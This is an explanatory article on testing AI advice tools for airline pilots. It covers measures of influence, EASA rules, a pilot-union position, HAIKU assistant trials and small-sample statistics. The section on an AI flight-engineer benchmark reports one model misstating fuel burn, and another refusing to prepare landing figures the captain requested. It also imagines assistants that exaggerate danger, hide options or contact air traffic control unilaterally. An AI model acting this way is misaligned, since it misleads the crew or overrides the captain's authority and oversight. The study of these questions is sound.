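| Berlin | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.875 |
| Düsseldorf | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
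| Frankfurt | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.750** |

Half of 1.75 is 0.875, so seven of the eight pilots would have had to choose differently for the group to match the baseline. The same calculation gives 0.375 for hints and 0.5 for hints and recommendations together. For the engine failure and heart attack scenarios, it gives 0.125 for every version, which is one pilot out of eight.

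Good advice should change decisions, and a tool can influence pilots strongly without taking away their authority. For example, most unaided pilots might choose airport A because nobody has told them that its stopping margin is short. If the tool displays the margin and they all choose airport B instead, its influence is large, but the pilots have still made the decision, and with better information.

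Low influence does not show that pilots kept their authority either. After the heart attack, half of the pilots with recommendations started with the top recommended airport and looked for reasons not to go there. They chose Casablanca, which nearly everyone would have chosen without recommendations, so the influence measure barely reflects how they reached the decision.

The five additional pilots who went to Hanover account for 0.625 of the 0.875. The other 0.25 comes from the two who chose Düsseldorf and Frankfurt. Both had set the recommendations aside, and they count towards the tool's influence only because no baseline pilot happened to choose those airports. Before interpreting the total, it helps to check which airports pilots moved to and whether those airports belong to the reference set.

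Small groups also inflate the figure. Two groups of eight will rarely make exactly the same choices even if the tool has no effect, and absolute differences can't cancel each other out. A way to check is to pool the 16 pilots from two groups and divide them into two groups of eight in every possible way, which gives 12,870 divisions. If the tool made no difference, the real groups should look like a typical division:

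| Version compared with baseline | Influence | Average over all divisions | Divisions with at least as much influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 0.875 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| Hints | 0.375 | 0.20 | 28% |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.30 | 15% |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of recommendations, but it could easily explain the other two figures. Larger groups reduce the problem. If pilots were equally likely to choose either of two airports and the tool had no effect, the measured influence would average 0.20 with eight pilots per group and 0.06 with eighty.

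### What regulators ask developers to show

The main human-factors rule for airliner cockpits in Europe is CS 25.1302, part of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes since 2007. It applies to equipment installed for the crew's use. Developers must show that the equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously, and that the crew can intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also let the crew manage the mistakes they can be expected to make with it.

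The time and steps a pilot needs to reject advice are obvious evidence for the part of the rule about intervening. Predictability could be harder to show for a language model that gives different answers to the same question. Because the rule covers installed equipment, it would not apply directly to an app on a portable tablet.

Kirwan notes that requirements like CS 25.1302 grew out of decades of experience, including accidents, and doubts that this approach can keep up with AI. After electronic displays first replaced dials in airliners, automation contributed to a series of accidents. He also argues that training alone will not enable pilots to follow how an AI system reaches its answers, so the system must also explain them.

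EASA wrote its 2024 concept paper partly to fill this gap, and can apply it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The paper lists shared operational authority among the main challenges of new forms of human-AI teamwork. Its human-factors guidance covers explanations during operation, teamwork, the style of interaction, and what happens when the user makes an error or the system fails.

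In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for "a clear and workable human role", including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask developers which decisions a system may influence and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. The first question matters even for a tool that only recommends airports, because the diversion study found that recommendations can change most pilots' choices.

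The formal rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people overseeing such systems must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to over-reliance on it, and disregard or reverse it.

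Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA's account of the proposal. The proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, and a system's potential effect on safety also determines how much evidence its developers must provide. Explanations and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and keep monitoring the system in service.

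Public comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Cockpit tools therefore do not have to comply with either proposal yet.

EASA's descriptions of the proposal focus on whether people understand the system and can intervene. They give no minimum share of bad advice that pilots should catch. A developer could therefore show only that the override works and that pilots know how to use it. This would establish that pilots have the practical ability to refuse advice, but it would not test their effective authority.

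Kirwan's own list, developed for HAIKU, has 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. It covers more than a regulator would, including staff competence, well-being and organisational practices, because these can affect whether people detect an AI's errors. HAIKU applied the list to two cockpit prototypes and one for control towers, and Kirwan reports that the design teams found the approach acceptable. This is evidence that designers can work with the requirements, but tests with pilots are needed to show whether pilots keep more control over a system that meets them.

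### Offering options or joining in

Pilots' associations want a firmer limit than EASA has proposed. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA call for systems that "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". They say the pilot should see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, choose one or none, and start any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses an AI system's output.

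Part of the argument is about liability. If software takes part in a decision, it may be unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result, and the associations fear that people will then act to avoid blame instead of choosing the best option. A captain might follow a doubtful recommendation because doing so is easier to defend afterwards than an override that went wrong. Simulator studies will tend to miss this pressure on effective authority because participants don't face an investigation.

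ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its user at any time. Researchers could use the records this requires to compare pilots' explanations with what was on the screen.

In comments to Halldale, ECA warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority. That position conflicts with EASA's Level 2B, at which the software makes some decisions under supervision.

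Aircraft and avionics developers argue for a more active assistant. Engineers from Embraer and Thales worked with French researchers on a HAIKU prototype that helps crews choose a new route or airport. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2026) argue that pilots and software will reach better decisions faster if they can exchange high-level goals. The pilot tells the assistant what matters most instead of sorting through routes, and the assistant shows how far each route achieves it. The engineers treat the pilot and the assistant as a single system when they analyse hazards, because safety depends on how the two divide roles, responsibilities and authority. The paper describes work in progress and has no results on whether decisions improved.

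Setting the goals could give pilots more authority than choosing from a finished list, because the goals determine what goes on the list. It could also give them less, if they don't understand the goals or the software interprets them differently. Offering options doesn't guarantee authority either. In the diversion study, the recommending tool offered up to three airports and left the choice to the pilot, but six of eight pilots still followed its recommendation to Hanover. Its design seems close to what the associations want, although it showed no level of confidence.

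### Three kinds of assistance with six pilots

In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested early versions of the HAIKU assistant with six airline pilots, who averaged 9,045 flight hours. The pilots worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich on an interactive mock-up, with weather typical of each season. They thought aloud, then answered questions about usefulness, usability and trust.

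Pilots steered the assistant by ranking three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which meant preserving their own mental capacity. They could not trade safety for these goals. The display showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100 percent, and the scenario assumed that every proposed route was safe.

Each pilot tried three kinds of assistance, named after EASA's levels:

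| Kind of assistance | What it proposed |
|---|---|
| Decision support (1B) | Three routes that best served the pilot's first goal |
| Cooperative (2A) | One such route for minor threats, otherwise the same as decision support |
| Collaborative (2B) | Two routes, one that spread the loss evenly over the other two goals and one that weighed their losses against the gain for the first goal |

Pilots rated decision support the most useful overall, followed by collaborative assistance and then cooperative assistance, though all three scored above 5 out of 10. The researchers had expected decisions to be better with cooperative assistance than with decision support, and better still with collaborative assistance. In interviews, pilots said they liked having several options. They understood passenger comfort and profitability well, but found their own cognitive comfort harder to assess.

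Pilots decided quickly with cooperative assistance and took longer with the other two kinds. Hentati and colleagues suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route because it was available, even if it was not the best solution for them. If so, they decided faster but had less effective authority. But this observation covers only six people, and the researchers limited themselves to describing trends.

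The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of giving software more authority. In all three versions, the assistant loaded the new flight plan only when the pilot asked for it, so the versions differed mainly in how many routes the assistant offered and how it chose them. Pilots might have accepted a route just as quickly from a decision-support tool that offered only one. The study also couldn't test whether pilots would reject an unsafe route, because every route in the mock-up was assumed to be safe. A follow-up could keep the number of routes constant, vary what the software may do without the pilot's permission, and include a route with a detectable flaw.

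The difficulty with cognitive comfort matters for any tool that pilots control by setting goals. A captain who prioritizes cognitive comfort without knowing how that will change the assistant's behavior has changed a setting without making a decision. Hentati and colleagues recommend training pilots in the model behind each goal.

### An AI crew member that argues with the captain

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* includes a fuel emergency in which an AI flight engineer argues with a scripted captain who is preoccupied with the landing gear. An assistant that only offers options would not have helped much there. No human pilot took part. Language models label each of the engineer's messages, and the label determines which of the captain's fixed lines comes next. In a check of 40 messages from the whole benchmark, people chose the same label as the models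 82.5 percent of the time.

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in the run described earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a failed run of the same task, told the captain that the blinking fuel-pump lights were normal and put consumption at 1,800 pounds an hour. The engines were really burning about 13,200. After seeing the correct figure, the model still calculated the landing fuel as if the approach would begin at once. The captain wanted another 15 minutes first, and the model itself allowed 10 for the approach:

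fuel needed = (15 + 10) × 220 = 5,500 pounds

The aircraft had 5,000 pounds of fuel left. The model kept preparing the landing figures and never gave the captain a time by which he had to start. An engine then ran out of fuel.

In one group of the benchmark's tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on these tasks with 94 percent, while Fable scored 85, DeepSeek V4 Pro 48, and the weakest model 22. Most failures came after the model had recognised the danger. An assistant that mentions low fuel once and then helps with the captain's plan leaves the captain's authority intact, but repeats what went wrong on United Airlines Flight 173.

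Speaking up supports the captain's authority when it gives him a fact or a deadline and leaves the decision to him. Fable did this when it converted pounds of fuel into minutes and pointed out that the cabin was ready. The captain then called for the approach himself. Crew resource management teaches first officers to do much the same.

But Fable also refused to prepare the landing figures for another 15 minutes of circling. This is more questionable, because the captain had asked for that information. Fable could have made the same point by preparing the figures and showing that the tanks would be empty before touchdown. An assistant would more clearly displace the captain's authority if it exaggerated the danger, hid a workable option, contacted air traffic control on its own, or kept arguing after the captain had heard the facts and given a good reason for his choice.

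The test can't distinguish a helpful assistant from one that is merely persistent, because the captain is always wrong. Researchers could pair each such flight with one in which the captain's plan is sound and the assistant is mistaken, perhaps because of a faulty fuel sensor. Suppose two assistants each argue with 20 captains in both situations:

| | Captains persuaded when their plan was unsafe | Captains persuaded when their plan was sound |
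|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Assistant 2 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

If researchers test only unsafe plans, the two assistants look equally good, because researchers won't see that Assistant 2 also talks most captains out of good decisions. With Assistant 2, the captains' own judgement therefore has little effect on what they decide. This comparison would need real pilots who can check the fuel and argue back. Once the script allows it, the scripted captain gives way to any message that names the deadline and addresses his worry, even if the assistant is wrong.

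## What can be learned from a few dozen pilots

Comparing two arguing assistants would require 40 captains, 20 for each. The 2024 diversion study had two captains among its 32 pilots, and most other simulator studies of cockpit advice had three to 24 pilots. Samples this small can reveal serious problems with a tool, but they can also miss them, and they give poor estimates of how often the problems occur.

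### Why it is hard to find more pilots

Pay is only part of the reason. The diversion study paid its 32 pilots €150 each, which *Beyond Recommendations* calls a typical rate for professionals. The total was €4,800, so tripling the sample would have cost less than €10,000 more. Students are much cheaper. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a study of decision support for drone operators, paid 25 officer cadets and student veterans $50 each for two and a half hours.

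Access to pilots and simulators is the harder problem. Airline pilots work irregular rosters, and researchers compete with training departments for time in full-motion simulators. Pilots also need a type rating, a qualification for a particular aircraft model, which limits who can test a tool built for the A320. Anyone who has already seen the planted error is no longer a suitable tester. *Simultaneous fMRI and tDCS for Enhancing Training of Flight Tasks*, a brain-stimulation study, stopped at 26 glider pilots because of the pandemic, scarce scanner time and the small number of pilots living nearby.

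Even a flying school may have too few people for a study. *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness* tested 51 cadets from a cohort of only about 200 in China, although its planning calculation suggested testing about 150. The researchers could have recruited from other schools but preferred cadets with the same training.

Regulators accept even smaller samples when they certify cockpit equipment. CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), agreed by the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US authorities, rejects tests with a single crew because individuals vary too much. It sets a minimum of three to five crews and recommends as many as practicable. These tests look for faults in a design, and a few crews can find the common ones:

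chance of seeing a problem = 1 − (1 − share of crews affected)ⁿ

If a confusing display misleads one crew in three, a test with five crews has an 87 percent chance of revealing the problem. If it misleads one crew in ten, the chance is 41 percent.

### Which pilots take part

Pilots differ by airline, rank, region and experience, and any of these may affect how they treat advice. Researchers can recruit similar pilots, which makes a tool's effect easier to see but limits the conclusions to pilots like them. *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025), for example, tested 23 expert pilots, all men from China Eastern Airlines. Researchers can instead recruit a varied group, as *ATCion* did with 12 pilots who had between zero and 1,300 hours in command, but in a group that small and varied, one or two unusual pilots can change the average.

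Covering every combination of rank, region and experience is not realistic. Two ranks, three regions and two levels of experience make 12 combinations, but the diversion study had only eight pilots per version. *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (2026) acknowledges that its four participants are too few for any trustworthy conclusion about pilots in general.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends including some pilots close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000, a mix of captains and first officers, and, where practical, at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. By this standard, the diversion study did well on flight hours but poorly on rank and region. A varied sample is more likely to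 reveal a problem that affects only beginners, but it doesn't show how common the problem is among all pilots.

For certification tests, GAMA prefers ordinary airline pilots and ranks the manufacturer's development test pilots last. Anyone who helped design the system or write the scenarios should not take part. The concern about relying on test pilots goes back to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Claims Journal (2019) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board doubted whether test pilots could adequately predict how average crews would react, and mentions using randomly selected pilots from around the world as a possible solution.

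Most researchers recruit whoever they can reach. When participants pass the invitation on, as in the diversion study, one enthusiastic pilot can bring in several others. Open invitations can produce larger samples, but the participants are often less experienced. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking* covers studies that recruited small-aircraft and helicopter pilots through websites, flying clubs and mailing lists. The seven quantitative studies had up to 364 participants each, but 60 percent of the pilots held only a private licence.

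An invitation to try an AI assistant probably also attracts pilots who like technology. These pilots may accept the assistant's advice too readily, or they may know better than most how software fails, so it's hard to say which way this biases the result. Researchers can reduce the problem by advertising a study of diversion decisions without mentioning AI. Better still, an airline could invite a random selection of its pilots, and the researchers could report how many declined.

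Randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without the tool makes the groups similar on average, so a difference between them is evidence about the tool. The volunteers may still be unlike other pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* says that each pilot was assigned to a version, but not whether this was done at random. The published list of participants gives some reassurance that the groups were similar, since median flight experience was 2,590 hours in the baseline group and 2,750 in the recommendations group.

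### Recalculating the Hanover result

The study's main comparison was between pilots with recommendations and pilots without AI after Hamburg airport closed:

| | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | **7** | **9** | **16** |

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts possibilities instead of relying on an approximation. The test assumes that the tool made no difference. Under that assumption, the same seven pilots would have chosen Hanover whichever version they had, and six of them were in the recommendations group only by chance.

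There are 11,440 ways to pick which 7 of the 16 pilots choose Hanover. The next step is to count the ways that put at least six of them in the recommendations group:

exactly six = (6 of 8 with recommendations) × (1 of 8 in the baseline) = 28 × 8 = 224

all seven = (7 of 8 with recommendations) × (0 of 8 in the baseline) = 8 × 1 = 8

p = (224 + 8) / 11,440 = 232 / 11,440 = 0.020

If the tool had no effect, a result this lopsided would therefore turn up about once in 50 studies. But a different result from just one pilot would change that figure considerably. With five over-reliant pilots instead of six, the same calculation gives 476/8,008, or 0.059. With six, but two in the baseline group instead of one, it gives 0.066. Neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

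The study also made three such comparisons, one for each AI version, and each extra test increases the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The study's p-value of 0.020 is slightly too high to meet that threshold.

The test was one-sided, so it could detect an increase in over-reliance but not a decrease. This was reasonable because the researchers expected an increase. A two-sided test, which counts equally lopsided results in both directions, gives a p-value of 0.041.

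The researchers had predicted that hints would cause less over-reliance than recommendations, but none of these tests compares the AI versions with each other. Comparing recommendations (six of eight) with hints (four of eight) gives a one-sided p-value of 0.30, and comparing recommendations with the combined version (three of eight) gives 0.16. Recommendations differed significantly from the baseline and hints did not, but this does not establish that hints are safer.

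### Why the interval includes 1

*Beyond Recommendations* also reports a relative risk, the rate of over-reliance with recommendations divided by the rate in the baseline group. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. The published 95 percent interval includes 1, although the test was significant:

relative risk = (6/8) / (1/8) = 6

standard error of its logarithm = √(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) = 0.957

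95% interval = e^(ln 6 ± 1.96 × 0.957) = 0.92 to 39.18

The interval includes 1 partly because it is two-sided, while the test is one-sided. A one-sided interval uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, which puts its lower limit at 1.24, above 1. The interval also relies on an approximation that works badly with so few cases. The single over-reliant baseline pilot contributes the term 1/1, which is larger than all the other terms combined. This approximation is why the interval includes 1 even though the two-sided exact test gives p = 0.041.

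The upper limit is also higher than the relative risk could be if 12.5 percent of pilots over-rely without the tool. The relative risk would then be at most 8, even if every pilot with the tool over-relied. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* warns that intervals can exceed such limits and considers the difference in risk still relevant. Here the difference is 62.5 percentage points, and Newcombe's method, a standard one for small samples, gives an interval from about 14 to 83 points. Recommendations probably increased over-reliance in this scenario, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest increase to a very large one.

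### How often a small study misses a real effect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose a tool raises the share of over-reliant pilots from 12.5 to 50 percent, which no airline would accept. With eight pilots per group, the one-sided test reaches significance only in these cases:

| Over-reliant pilots in the baseline group | Chance of this | Over-reliant pilots needed with the tool | Chance of reaching that number |
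|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | at least 4 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 39.3% | at least 6 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 19.6% | at least 7 | 3.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 6.6% | 8 | 0.4% |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives:

power = 0.344 × 0.637 + 0.393 × 0.145 + 0.196 × 0.035 + 0.066 × 0.004 = 0.28

The study would miss this effect about 72 times in 100, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the tool is safe. The result for hints was also non-significant, but the interval for the relative risk runs from 0.56 to 28.40, which is compatible with hints nearly halving the risk or multiplying it by 28. With 24 pilots per group, power would exceed the usual target of 80 percent, but testing four versions of the tool would then require 96 pilots.

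Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. In the example, the true difference is 37.5 percentage points, but the smallest difference that can be significant is 50 points, when four pilots with the tool over-rely and no baseline pilot does. Significant results would average about 62 points. Any significant result from a study this small would overestimate the effect, so the 62.5 points in the Hanover scenario may well be too high.

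For the same reason, researchers shouldn't calculate a study's power from its own results. Using the observed rates of 75 and 12.5 percent would give the diversion study a power of 68 percent, but that figure is right only if the true rates match the observed ones. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) calls such calculations "treacherously misleading", especially for small studies. It also notes that a positive finding is less likely to be true when power is low.

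A sample-size calculation is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, an eye-tracking study that included 30 airline pilots, assumed large effects because earlier aviation research had found them. On that assumption, it needed 8, 32 or 52 participants, depending on the test. But if earlier studies were small, their published effects are probably exaggerated, and studies planned from them will be too small as well. It is safer to base the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter to an airline.

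Asking a language model to play the participants is not a substitute for recruiting them. In a revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Claude Opus 5.5 imitated people using interviews with them. Its answers overstated the effects in several psychology experiments so much that researchers relying on them would have planned for 3 to 20 people per condition when they needed 21 to 145.

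### When no pilot makes the mistake

Suppose 20 pilots each face one planted error and all of them reject it. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. A 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a run of 20 successes would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The study therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 14 percent, or about one pilot in seven. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 15 percent here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases. The exact formula works for smaller samples. It also works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot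 studies transitioning therapies* points out for preliminary medical trials. At 99 percent confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate for 20 pilots is 21 percent.

A bound of 1 percent would require 299 pilots with no failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers also apply the rule to separate age groups and sexes. The bounds for subgroups can be almost useless, however. If a study has only two captains and both reject the bad advice, the exact bound on the failure rate for captains is 78 percent.

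Finding zero failures also means little if the researchers were unlikely to notice them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied, and for how long. In a cockpit study, a researcher who records only which airport the pilot chose will miss cases where the pilot accepted a faulty fuel figure from the tool but still chose a good airport.

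Upper bounds are a poor way to compare tools. If pilots using one tool make no mistakes in 20 trials, and pilots using another make one mistake in 100, the upper bounds on the mistake rates are 14 and 5 percent. The second tool looks better because it was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and can lead to incoherent comparisons.

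### Why 20 decisions by five pilots are not 20 trials

The bound of 14 percent assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states. Four decisions from each of five pilots do not meet these conditions. A pilot who checks the fuel the first time will probably check it the other three times, so the later decisions add less information than the first.

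In an extreme case, 30 percent of pilots follow every bad recommendation and the other 70 percent never do. The overall failure rate is 30 percent. Twenty different pilots would almost never produce a perfect record:

20 pilots, one decision each: 0.7²⁰ = 0.0008

5 pilots, four decisions each: 0.7⁵ = 0.17

Even if nearly a third of all pilots followed every error the tool made, about one in six studies with five pilots would find no pilot who followed any.

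Real pilots are less consistent than this. Statisticians describe the similarity between one person's decisions by a correlation, ρ, and use it to estimate how many independent decisions the data are worth:

effective number = total decisions / (1 + (decisions per pilot − 1) × ρ)

For 20 decisions by five pilots without a failure, this gives roughly:

| Correlation within a pilot | Effective number of decisions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
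|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 31% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

When nobody fails, researchers cannot tell from the data which row applies, because they cannot see whether failures cluster in certain pilots. They have to take the correlation from another study or report the 45 percent bound for five pilots.

Results from pilots in the same crew are also not independent. *Heart Rate Variability and Performance of Commercial Airline Pilots during Flight Simulations* describes 30 A320 pilots who formed 15 crews and flew three simulated flights each, which gives 90 pilot records but only 45 crew flights from 15 crews. If two pilots in a crew agree on an airport, they have made one decision. Pilots trained by the same airline may also resemble each other, and Fisher's test on the Hanover choices does not account for this.

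### What the remedies can and cannot repair

Researchers can get more out of a small sample in several ways:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated measures with a mixed model | Differences between pilots that hide the tool's effect | Too few or unrepresentative pilots | Longer sessions, and pilots who become suspicious |
| Bayesian analysis with stated priors | Neglect of earlier evidence | Missing data | Work on justifying the priors, and disputes over them |
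| One main outcome fixed in advance | False alarms from testing many things | Low power | Other findings become tentative |
| Several sites with shared scenarios | Low power, samples from a single region | Flaws in the shared scenarios | Coordination, translation, secrecy |
| Qualitative analysis | Not knowing why pilots decided as they did | Uncertain failure rates | Many hours of transcribing and coding |

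A mixed model allows for repeated decisions by the same pilot. For errors, it might look like this:

log-odds of an error = average + effect of the tool + this pilot's tendency + this scenario's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. The model gives each pilot a personal tendency, so it doesn't treat 20 decisions by five pilots as 20 separate trials. When every pilot flies with and without the tool, the model can also compare each pilot's results under the two conditions. This comparison is how *Eyes on the Mission* could plan for 80 percent power with 25 participants, assuming a medium-sized effect.

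When the aim is to estimate how often pilots in general fail, adding pilots helps more than adding decisions per pilot. Suppose decisions by the same pilot have a correlation of 0.5. Eight pilots who make one decision each provide 8 independent decisions. If they make four each, their 32 decisions give as much information as 12.8 independent ones, and further decisions from the same pilots can't raise this above 16. Mixed models also work less well when errors are rare, because a handful of failures gives little information about how much pilots differ.

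Bayesian analysis combines the new data with a prior, a statement of which failure rates were plausible beforehand. The choice of prior matters most when there are few data. For 20 independent trials without a failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95 percent upper bound of 13 percent on the failure rate. Another widely used neutral prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives 9 percent. If researchers instead use a prior equivalent to data from eight earlier pilots, two of whom followed a similar error, the bound is 16 percent.

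Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using the available knowledge openly because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For a cockpit tool, researchers should publish the prior before the study and show the results under several other priors. Readers can then see whether the tool looks safe only because of a developer's optimistic prior.

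A small sample can be inconclusive even with Bayesian methods. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) simulated 1,000 repetitions of its experiment on how people work with artificial agents. With 25 participants, the analysis clearly supported the hypothesis about how efficient the communication seemed in 90 percent of the repetitions, but it clearly supported the hypothesis about the number of errors in only 41 percent. The researchers based the simulations on their own results, so these figures may be too optimistic.

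Choosing one main outcome in advance takes almost no effort and reduces the risk of false positives. Three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one, and a study that also measures decision time, workload and trust can easily run dozens of tests. If the diversion study had registered recommendations against baseline as its main comparison, the p-value of 0.020 would have needed no correction. But researchers are bound by their choice even if it turns out to be the wrong one. If the study had instead registered the comparison between recommendations and hints, its main result would have been a p-value of 0.30.

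Pooling data across laboratories is the most direct way to increase statistical power. If three laboratories each tested eight pilots per version, they would have 24 per version in total, enough to raise the power in the earlier example from 28 to over 80 percent. Using laboratories in different regions would also make the sample more varied. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) took a similar approach in software engineering, with a "family of experiments". The researchers planned it by estimating the power for each of ten outcomes with groups of 5 to 100 people.

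For cockpit tools, every site would need the same software, training and planted errors. Some differences would remain. For example, a pilot in Singapore may not know that Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg. The analysis should therefore allow the tool's effect to vary between sites, though three sites are too few to measure that variation well. Any flaw in a shared scenario would also affect every site. If every site had used the display that marked slightly wet runways in red, the larger sample would have made the estimate more precise, but the display would still have confounded it.

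Qualitative analysis can expose such flaws. In the diversion study, two researchers independently labelled what pilots said in four transcripts and agreed on 269 detailed codes in 18 groups. One of them then coded the remaining transcripts. The analysis revealed the influence of the red markings, and that two baseline pilots had avoided Hanover for reasons other than traffic. A statistical test on the choices could not have shown either. But one person coded most of the material, and pilots do not say everything they think, so the number of pilots who mention a reason is a poor estimate of how common it is.

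CATA requires observation as well as interviews, because crews do not notice all their errors. Observers should record hesitation and unexpected strategies, then ask about them in a neutral debriefing. If even one pilot misreads the stopping margin and can explain why, that may be enough to justify changing the display, whatever the failure rate.
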